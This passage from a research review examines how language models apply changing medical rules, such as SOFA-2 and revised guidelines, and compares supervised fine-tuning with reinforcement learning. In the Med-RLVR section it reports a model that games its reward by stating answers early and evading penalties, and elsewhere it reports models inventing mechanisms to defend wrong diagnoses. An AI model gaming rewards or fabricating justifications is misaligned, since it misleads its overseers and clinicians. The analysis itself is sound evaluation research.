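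Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly better than the best models that Kim and colleagues tested: DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). One of the bizarre errors came on a question where an amputation made the usual blood-pressure measurement impossible. o1 proposed measuring on the forehead and made up special cuffs for it.

Low scores did not always mean inflexible reasoning, however. Several models specialised in medicine scored close to zero because they wandered off the subject.

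Shidara and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models at their highest reasoning settings. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians' scores. GPT-5.1 rejected the forehead measurement and based treatment on the patient's condition. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that the strongest models are generally unable to let an unusual fact override a familiar pattern, at least on questions of this kind.

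The comparison with humans is rough because it included only five physicians, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 55% to 75%. On 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%, while the physicians averaged 36%. But choosing questions because physicians failed them guarantees the physicians a low score, so this result does not show that the model is less prone to fixation in general. A fair comparison would use a new group of physicians.

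The newer models could also have benefited from seeing the questions in training, since Kim and colleagues had made them public. Several of the same researchers have since built a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, which would reduce that risk. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

*MedEinst* (2026), another test of fixation, divides the failures of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three types. Some answers never mentioned the decisive evidence. Others mentioned it but still gave the most likely diagnosis. In the third type, which the researchers associate with advanced models such as GPT-5, the model invented a medical mechanism to reconcile the contradictory evidence with its wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 classified the failures, and human experts checked some of its classifications. The distinction matters for testing exceptions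 because a longer chain of thought may help a model that overlooks the exception but not one that invents a reason to discount it.

### Following a guideline in a particular case

Models have become much better at following clinical guidelines, which contain rules that doctors use. Researchers wrote 201 patient scenarios based on 43 guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, and asked 17 models which drugs they would recommend. An automated system graded 118,992 recommendations. F1 scores rose from 32.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model from 2022, to 45.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best from 2023, and 73.0% for o1-preview, from 2024.

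That is rapid progress, but the test cannot show whether the newer models apply rules better or know more of them. All the most recent models did better when given the current guideline text, so part of their remaining error came from missing knowledge. Accuracy was lower for patients with several illnesses, where a model has to combine recommendations and notice conflicts between them. Even the best models sometimes suggested dangerous treatments.

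Newer models show a similar difference between knowing a guideline and using it. *NPCBench* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0% on recalling guidelines, 92.5% on applying a single recommendation and 71.9% on planning the care of a whole case. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored nearly the same on recall and single recommendations, but 63.5% and 51.8% respectively on planning. The three parts use different questions and marking, so the fall from 94.0% to 71.9% is not a pure measure of lost ability. The difference between two models on the same planning cases is easier to interpret, and it could not have been predicted from their knowledge of the guidelines.

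The difference widens further in conversation. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), eight leading models detected between 71.1% and 89.6% of guideline recommendations but adhered to only 21.8% to 63.2% of them over several turns of a simulated consultation. The researchers note that such a test can show that a model fails in at least one situation, but not that a model that follows a recommendation in one conversation will follow it in another.

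### When the rule itself changes

All these tests leave the medical rules unchanged, but SOFA-2, the revised organ score, changes how points are assigned. For example, a coma scale total of 9 now earns 2 points instead of 3.

A one-point difference between the two versions can change a diagnosis. Suppose a patient with a suspected infection has a coma scale total of 11 one day and 9 the next, while another organ score rises by 1 point under both versions. With the original SOFA, the brain score rises from 2 to 3, so the total rises by 2, which meets the criterion for sepsis. With SOFA-2, the brain score stays at 2 and the total rises by only 1. A hospital that applied the existing sepsis rule to SOFA-2 totals would therefore not diagnose sepsis from the same measurements.

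SOFA-2 also uses information that the original score did not. Lobo and colleagues explain that the lung score can now use a pulse oximeter reading instead of a blood sample, and that treatment for delirium counts towards the brain score. The kidney score covers patients who qualify for dialysis but cannot get it because it is unavailable. Fine-tuning a model on the original score did not require any of this information, so retraining it only on the new cutoffs would not be enough.

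A tester who wants to know which version of SOFA a model is using has to check the scores themselves, not just whether the total reaches 2. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* scored the same patients both ways. The median total was 7 under the original score and 6 under SOFA-2. The median lung score fell from 2 to 1, while the median kidney score rose from 0 to 1. But the two versions agreed on whether the total reached 2 for 97.8% of patients, so a model that had never learned SOFA-2 would pass almost every item of a test based only on that threshold.

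Ranzani and colleagues published their revision online on 29 October 2025. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the published revision cannot have been in its pretraining data. A test of whether the model can apply the new cutoffs must therefore state them in the prompt.

#### What models remember of old guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how outdated models' medical knowledge is. They compared successive versions of real guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. The answer choices for each question are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

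GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1%, and one of the two answers that neither guideline supported 2.9%. Its remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know". It chose the superseded recommendation about five times as often as an unsupported answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose the superseded recommendation 25.3% of the time and an unsupported answer 14.0%.

Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it declined gradually, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because new guidelines appear less often in the training text than older, widely cited ones. Newer guidelines might also be more detailed and harder to ask about, which would produce the same trend.

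The researchers then asked about the older guideline, naming its year in the question. A model that took the year into account would switch to the older recommendation, but accuracy across the models fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines. For some guidelines, the researchers also asked whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the switch at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. This test is severe because it requires a coherent pattern across dozens of answers, but a model that knew both the rules and their dates should pass it.

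Search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on the old guidelines from 37.7% to as much as 51.9%. In one failure that the researchers examined closely, the model retrieved the right guideline but also other documents that conflicted with it.

#### Applying a revision stated in the prompt

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation, so the models did not have to rely on memory or search. The study's 1,709 revisions include 116 changed thresholds, as well as new doses, additions and changes to which patients a recommendation covers.

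The researchers judged separately whether each answer reflected the change in guidance, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every relevant part of the revision. The table gives the percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
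| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised nearly every change, but more than a fifth of its answers had an omission or error. Larger models in the same family scored better overall, but the gap between recognising a change and applying it did not narrow significantly.

Qwen3-4B did not fully apply the updated guidance in 41.5% of its answers, mostly for reasons other than keeping the old rule. Only 5.9% retained outdated content, and 4.5% mixed old and new guidance. More often, the model omitted a detail or a condition, or named the wrong group of patients. When told to prioritize the updated evidence, it kept less outdated content, and its clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of answers that fully applied the guidance hardly changed, at 59.3%.

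Full application is also a demanding standard. If a recommendation has five parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. Longer recommendations were less likely to be applied in full, which fits this explanation. So a model could follow each new rule quite reliably and still have a large gap.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 144 did not fully apply the revision. They rated 61 of these clinically incorrect and the other 83 incomplete but acceptable. An omitted condition can be the exception to the rule. For example, a model might correctly recommend a drug but leave out "unless the patient has severe kidney disease."

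GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and marked the answers, so the clinicians' review also provides a check on its marking. On the reviewed sample, GPT-5 counted 57.3% of answers as complete, while the clinicians counted 52.0%. Because GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians, its marking is unlikely to have created the gap.

### Cases that no guideline covers

Guidelines mostly cover common conditions, so a model may be asked about a patient whom no written rule covers. Researchers have built questions about such patients from published case reports and required free-text answers. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly, and the best specialised medical model answered 42%. GPT-5.2 answered 82% correctly when given retrieved medical articles.

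The improvement suggests that many of the errors came from missing information, not from an inability to reason about an unfamiliar patient. But if one of the articles described a nearly identical case, the model may only have had to find the treatment and repeat it.

Correct answers are also harder to define when there is no guideline. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tests models on cancer treatment, using decisions from a guideline and unusual published cases. It scores the guideline decisions against the guideline's recommendations and the cases against what the treating doctor did. The researchers deliberately chose cases with unconventional treatment. A model that proposes a different but equally defensible treatment would be marked wrong.

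## How the training method affects generalisation

Staniek and colleagues taught their model every rule and exception by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked answers. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. On some tasks, reinforcement learning has produced a much smaller generalisation gap than supervised fine-tuning. But most of the difference seems to come from the training examples, because supervised fine-tuning did about as well once the examples included written reasoning.

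### Copying answers and rewarding attempts

Several of these studies use a card game in which the player must combine four cards into a calculation that equals 24, using each card once. With an ace worth 1, a 3, a 6 and a king worth 10, one solution is (10 × 3 − 6) × 1.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the cards x and a reference answer y*, and adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −log π(y*|x)

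where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y*. Reinforcement learning instead increases

expected reward = average of r(x, y) over the answers y that the model itself writes

When the reward r is checkable, a program calculates it, for instance as 1 if the calculation equals 24 and 0 if not.

The hand with the king has other correct solutions, such as 1 × (3 × 10 − 6). Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that supervised fine-tuning makes these solutions less likely whenever it makes the reference answer more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct solution equally, so it ties the model less closely to one way of writing the answer.

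Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains on text the model already produces. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews work that links the loss of earlier abilities to how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. In the experiments of *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised fine-tuning damaged performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did, across several datasets and model families. A model that could already follow a rule stated in its prompt might therefore keep that ability under reinforcement learning and lose it under supervised fine-tuning.

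Neither method favours the rule over a shortcut that always works in training. If a code's first letter identifies the right organ in every training record, a model that uses the letter receives the full reward. Rewarding only the final answer can be worse than training the model to copy a full inference chain, which at least exposes it to the steps. On Staniek and colleagues' data, a model that always answered "no sepsis" would usually receive the reward.

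### Face cards that change value

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) used the card game to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). The training prompts always gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10. The OOD test prompts gave them values of 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of these cards. Under the test rule, the hand with the king needs a different solution, such as (13 − 6 + 1) × 3.

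Chu and colleagues first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some supervised fine-tuning so that it would answer in the right format. They then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning, using equal amounts of computation. Success on the changed rule was 11.5% before this further training. It rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with more supervised fine-tuning. The in-distribution results appear only as curves, so the exact gap between in-distribution and changed-rule success can't be calculated.

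The contrast was larger in a navigation task. The model was trained to give directions as compass points and then tested with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps in this test rose from 80.8% before training to 91.8% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The model could already do the task with the new vocabulary, so supervised fine-tuning must have destroyed or suppressed that ability.

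The title overstates the card game results. A success rate of 15.0% is low, and the improvement depended on letting the model retry after receiving a program's feedback on its errors. Reinforcement learning improved OOD success by just 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt, compared with 5.99 points when it had ten. It also failed when the researchers skipped the initial supervised stage and, in the navigation task, when the model had already had far too much supervised training.

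The test also changes two things at once: the model has to use new values for the face cards, and it has to calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. The sentence about face cards was identical in every training prompt, so nothing in the examples indicated that it mattered. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, a model that ignores the sentence has learned a rule consistent with its training data.

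### Can better examples close the gap?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the unchanging prompt caused the poor generalisation. They gave models prompts with a new rule but marked the answers by the old one. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Staniek and colleagues used, succeeded on 68% of these hands, almost as many as in the in-distribution test (71%), so it was still applying the old rule despite the new instruction. The explanation fits their other model, from the Qwen family, less well, since it scored only 1% under the old rule.

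The researchers then varied the examples. In some training sets, the stated values of the face cards changed from prompt to prompt but never exceeded 10. In others, the reference answers included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives Llama's success rates.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 (ID) | Worth 5 | Worth 11 to 13 | Gap between ID and 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
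| Supervised, answers only, varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Supervised, with reasoning, varied prompts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Varied prompts taught the model to use the stated value when it was a familiar number such as 5, but did not help with values from 11 to 13. The same model also solved only 4% of hands containing numbers from 14 to 19, so unfamiliar arithmetic was probably the obstacle. Written reasoning largely overcame both problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning still did better on five-card hands, solving 37% compared with 23% for the best supervised model.

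These results refute the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorise. Chu and colleagues blamed the method because adding failed attempts and error messages to the training data had not helped. But those additions did not change the sentence about face cards.

However, the written reasoning in Lin and colleagues' supervised training data came from another model that they had first trained on the same game by reinforcement learning. They kept only its correct solutions. For each method, they also reported the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) with the highest average score over the tests, including the OOD ones. Someone who did not know in advance how the rule would change could not choose a checkpoint that way.

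OOD performance can rise and fall during training, so results depend on which checkpoint is tested. Jin and colleagues repeated the card experiment and tested the model at many stages. Success on the changed rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while ID accuracy kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but rarely beat the early peak, and it worked only when started from an intermediate range of checkpoints. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly restores OOD performance lost during longer supervised training. Stopping that training early would avoid the loss, but ID accuracy does not show when to stop.

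Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. Performance in several other fields dipped at first and then recovered. After eight passes through the data, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. With lower-quality solutions, coding accuracy fell to 20.4%.

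The length of the solutions may explain part of the disagreement, since the card game's reference answers were short. It can't explain all of it, because Jin and colleagues also saw a decline after training on a collection of mathematical reasoning. Their models were smaller and older, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same data. Ren and colleagues also tested other subjects rather than a changed rule, so their results don't show that a model trained for longer would apply new card values. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes improving generalisation through the data, by filtering the examples used to train models that process images and text.

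Staniek and colleagues' training data included written steps, but the prompts did not vary and never stated the rules. The model was therefore not trained to apply a rule given in the prompt, and might well fail to use the SOFA-2 thresholds if a prompt supplied them.

### Another bank of medical questions

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in medicine. (They are not the Zhang group that created SimpleLogic.) They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,178 exam questions from MedQA. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. On new MedQA questions, the model did about as well as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, its accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned model's.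 The researchers show the underlying accuracies only in a bar chart.

MMLU-Pro is out of distribution because its questions come from another source and differ in topic and format. The medical rules are the same, and nobody checked which of them the training questions had covered. The result is evidence of better transfer between exams, but it provides little evidence about learned rules or exceptions.

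This comparison is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning itself, because the supervised model had learned to output a letter with no reasoning, while the reinforcement-learning model wrote its reasoning first. In Lin and colleagues' card game, adding reasoning to supervised training closed most of the gap. A supervised model trained on worked solutions to the MedQA questions would have been a better comparison.

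Partway through training, the reinforced model learned its own shortcut, which was to state the answer at the start of its "reasoning" and then add an explanation. The researchers tried to penalise this, but the model learned other ways to reveal the answer early. A reward for the right letter is the same whether the model reasons its way to the answer or adds an explanation afterwards.

### Training on rules without medical content

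Another approach is to train a model on artificial rules and test whether it gets better at following rules in general. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the RuleBench benchmark for this purpose in *Beyond Instruction Following*. Each question comes with several if-then rules, only one of which applies. For example, a question about a family might come with the rule "if A has a brother B, and B has a daughter C, then A is the uncle of C". The model can fail by choosing the wrong rule or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the right one.

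The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on synthetic puzzles about character strings in which, again, only one of several rules applied. This supervised method, which they call inferential rule-following tuning, improved the model on all six RuleBench tasks. The gains ranged from 2.6 percentage points on family relations to 9.5 on DEER, a set of science questions.

Some of the gains may be smaller than reported, because elsewhere in the study the untuned model scores higher on three of the tasks in what appears to be the same test. On DEER, it scores 52.4% in the tuning comparison but 59.5% elsewhere, and using the higher score would reduce the gain from 9.5 points to 2.4. DEER probably has 42 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/42, so a gain of 2.4 points would be one question.

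RuleBench can also replace a rule's conclusion with a wrong one that the model must still follow. With these altered rules, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying harmful text fell from 99.7% to 8.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 100%. The reported gains from tuning are all for ordinary rules, so it is unclear whether the tuned model relied more on the rules it was given or made better use of what it already knew.

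*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares training on three kinds of inference. For deduction, models had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, they continued number sequences. For abduction, they worked backwards through logical formulas to find facts that would explain a conclusion. Larger models wrote the worked solutions, and smaller models learned to copy them.

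Training on deduction transferred best to the other kinds of inference, but not reliably. It improved induction and abduction in only 9 of 16 configurations each. In one configuration, training on deduction raised Qwen3-8B's deduction score from about 80% to 92%, and the model also scored 73% on induction and 35% on abduction. Training on abduction instead lowered its deduction score to 75%. On realistic tasks in ordinary language, the largest gain from any of the training was 14.6 points, and the kind of inference trained mattered much less. Qwen3-8B's best average on these tasks was 70.1% after deduction training and 69.3% after abduction training.

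The students probably did not learn valid deduction from these examples. The researchers did not remove wrong solutions, and one of the teachers, Llama 3.3 70B, solved only 33% of the deduction problems. Yet both students achieved their best realistic results with that teacher's solutions. They may have benefited from practice in writing out long arguments, whether or not the steps were correct.

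### Guidelines turned into programs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined both training methods with real medical rules. A language model extracted recommendations from clinical guidelines and turned each into a decision tree, which became a short Python function. The function takes facts about a patient and returns the guideline's decision. The researchers could run it on invented patients to produce any number of cases with known answers. They sampled patients so that the cases covered every condition in the tree, including rare exceptions that random sampling could miss.

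They also created counterfactual cases, in which the model must work out how the decision would change if one fact were different. For the SOFA score, a case might omit whether a patient is on dialysis but give a creatinine of 0.4, a urine output of 1,095 ml and a kidney score of 0. The model must infer that the patient is not on dialysis, since the score would otherwise be 4. It must then determine that the score would rise to 4 if urine output fell to 150 ml.

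This is close to the paired records that a good test of exceptions needs, but the researchers discarded every case in which the change didn't alter the decision. The remaining counterfactual cases therefore included ones like starting dialysis, which changes the kidney score, but none like starting chemotherapy, which doesn't. When a rule has only two possible outcomes, a model could answer every counterfactual question correctly by always switching from the original outcome to the other one.

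Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of case, followed by reinforcement learning on the ordinary ones, worked best, raising Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on four external medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Fine-tuning on the text of the guidelines lowered it to 48.5%. In this experiment, cases generated from the rules were much better training material than the text of the rules. But Shen and colleagues' main results don't include guidelines that were held out from training or had altered rules, so they don't show whether the model would apply a new exception.

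### Which comparisons are fair?

The table lists these experiments alongside the SOFA experiment. Calculating a gap between ID and OOD performance requires comparable scores for both, but several of the studies measured improvement over an untrained model instead.

| Study | What the researchers taught | What they held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Card game with face cards worth 10, by either method | Face cards worth 11 to 13 | No exact figure; OOD success 3.4% supervised, 15.0% reinforced |
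| Lin and colleagues, Llama | The same game | The same change | 71 points for supervised training on answers, 8 with reasoning and varied prompts, 16 reinforced |
| Zhang and colleagues | MedQA questions, by either method | Another question bank | No exact figure; similar ID accuracy, OOD about 8 points higher when reinforced |
| Sun and colleagues | Rules about strings, supervised | Six tasks with other rules | Not measured; gains of 2.6 to 9.5 points |
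| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Deduction, supervised | Induction and abduction | Not comparable; 92% on deduction, 73% and 35% on the others |
| Shen and colleagues | Cases from guidelines, both methods in turn | Four medical benchmarks | Not measured; average gain of 5.5 points |
| Staniek and colleagues | SOFA exceptions, supervised | Five diagnosis codes from known classes | 0 |

Chu and colleagues' comparison of the methods is reasonably fair, because both started from the same model and used equal computation. But their test is a doubtful measure of rule learning, since the training prompts never varied the rule. Lin and colleagues' best comparison is between reinforcement learning and supervised training with reasoning. Both models write out their steps, although the supervised one learned from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is unfair,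 because only one of their models could reason before answering.

The zero in the last row isn't comparable with the 8 or 16 points in the card game, because the card game tested a new rule and new numbers, while the held-out codes left the exception unchanged and shared their first letters with familiar codes. Staniek and colleagues tried only supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better or worse. They could test this by training the same Llama model with each method on the same records and comparing the two versions on codes such as I12, where the first letter is misleading. A program already computes every organ score, so its output could be used to reward each correct step as well as a correct verdict.

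### Letting a program apply the rule

A hospital could also use a program to apply the SOFA rules instead of training a model to do it. Staniek and colleagues acknowledge that such programs apply fixed rules exactly, and say their goal is "not to replace a calculator". They imagine a doctor correcting a model's output for local exceptions that no consensus rule covers. The model would then have to learn the exceptions from the corrections.

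Their experiments only simulate that situation. The researchers wrote down each exception and used a program to insert it into the training data, so the same program could have applied it to new patients. Learning from examples has a clearer advantage when doctors can correct individual cases but can't state the rule behind their corrections. The researchers note that even then, inductive logic programming can learn exceptions from corrected examples. This method produces explicit rules, which a doctor could read and check.

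Even with a program, the model still has to extract values from a doctor's notes and forecast the next day's measurements, and it may have to choose which rule applies. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) describes existing prompting methods, including some that use a solver to check the reasoning, as brittle when the right rule is hard to locate. The model may also have to translate a guideline into code, as in MedGuideX. A translation error is serious because the program would repeat it for every patient the faulty rule covers, but a person can find and correct it in one place.

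Unfamiliar exceptions remain a problem too. A program with a list of the eleven diagnosis codes from Staniek and colleagues' training data would miss N19. One solution is to have the model decide whether N19 is a chronic kidney disease and let the program adjust the score. The model would then answer a much narrower question, and a tester could measure its generalisation gap on that question alone. The separation also blocks some shortcuts because the program never receives the rest of the record, as with recursive language models, which pass on only the answer to each subproblem.
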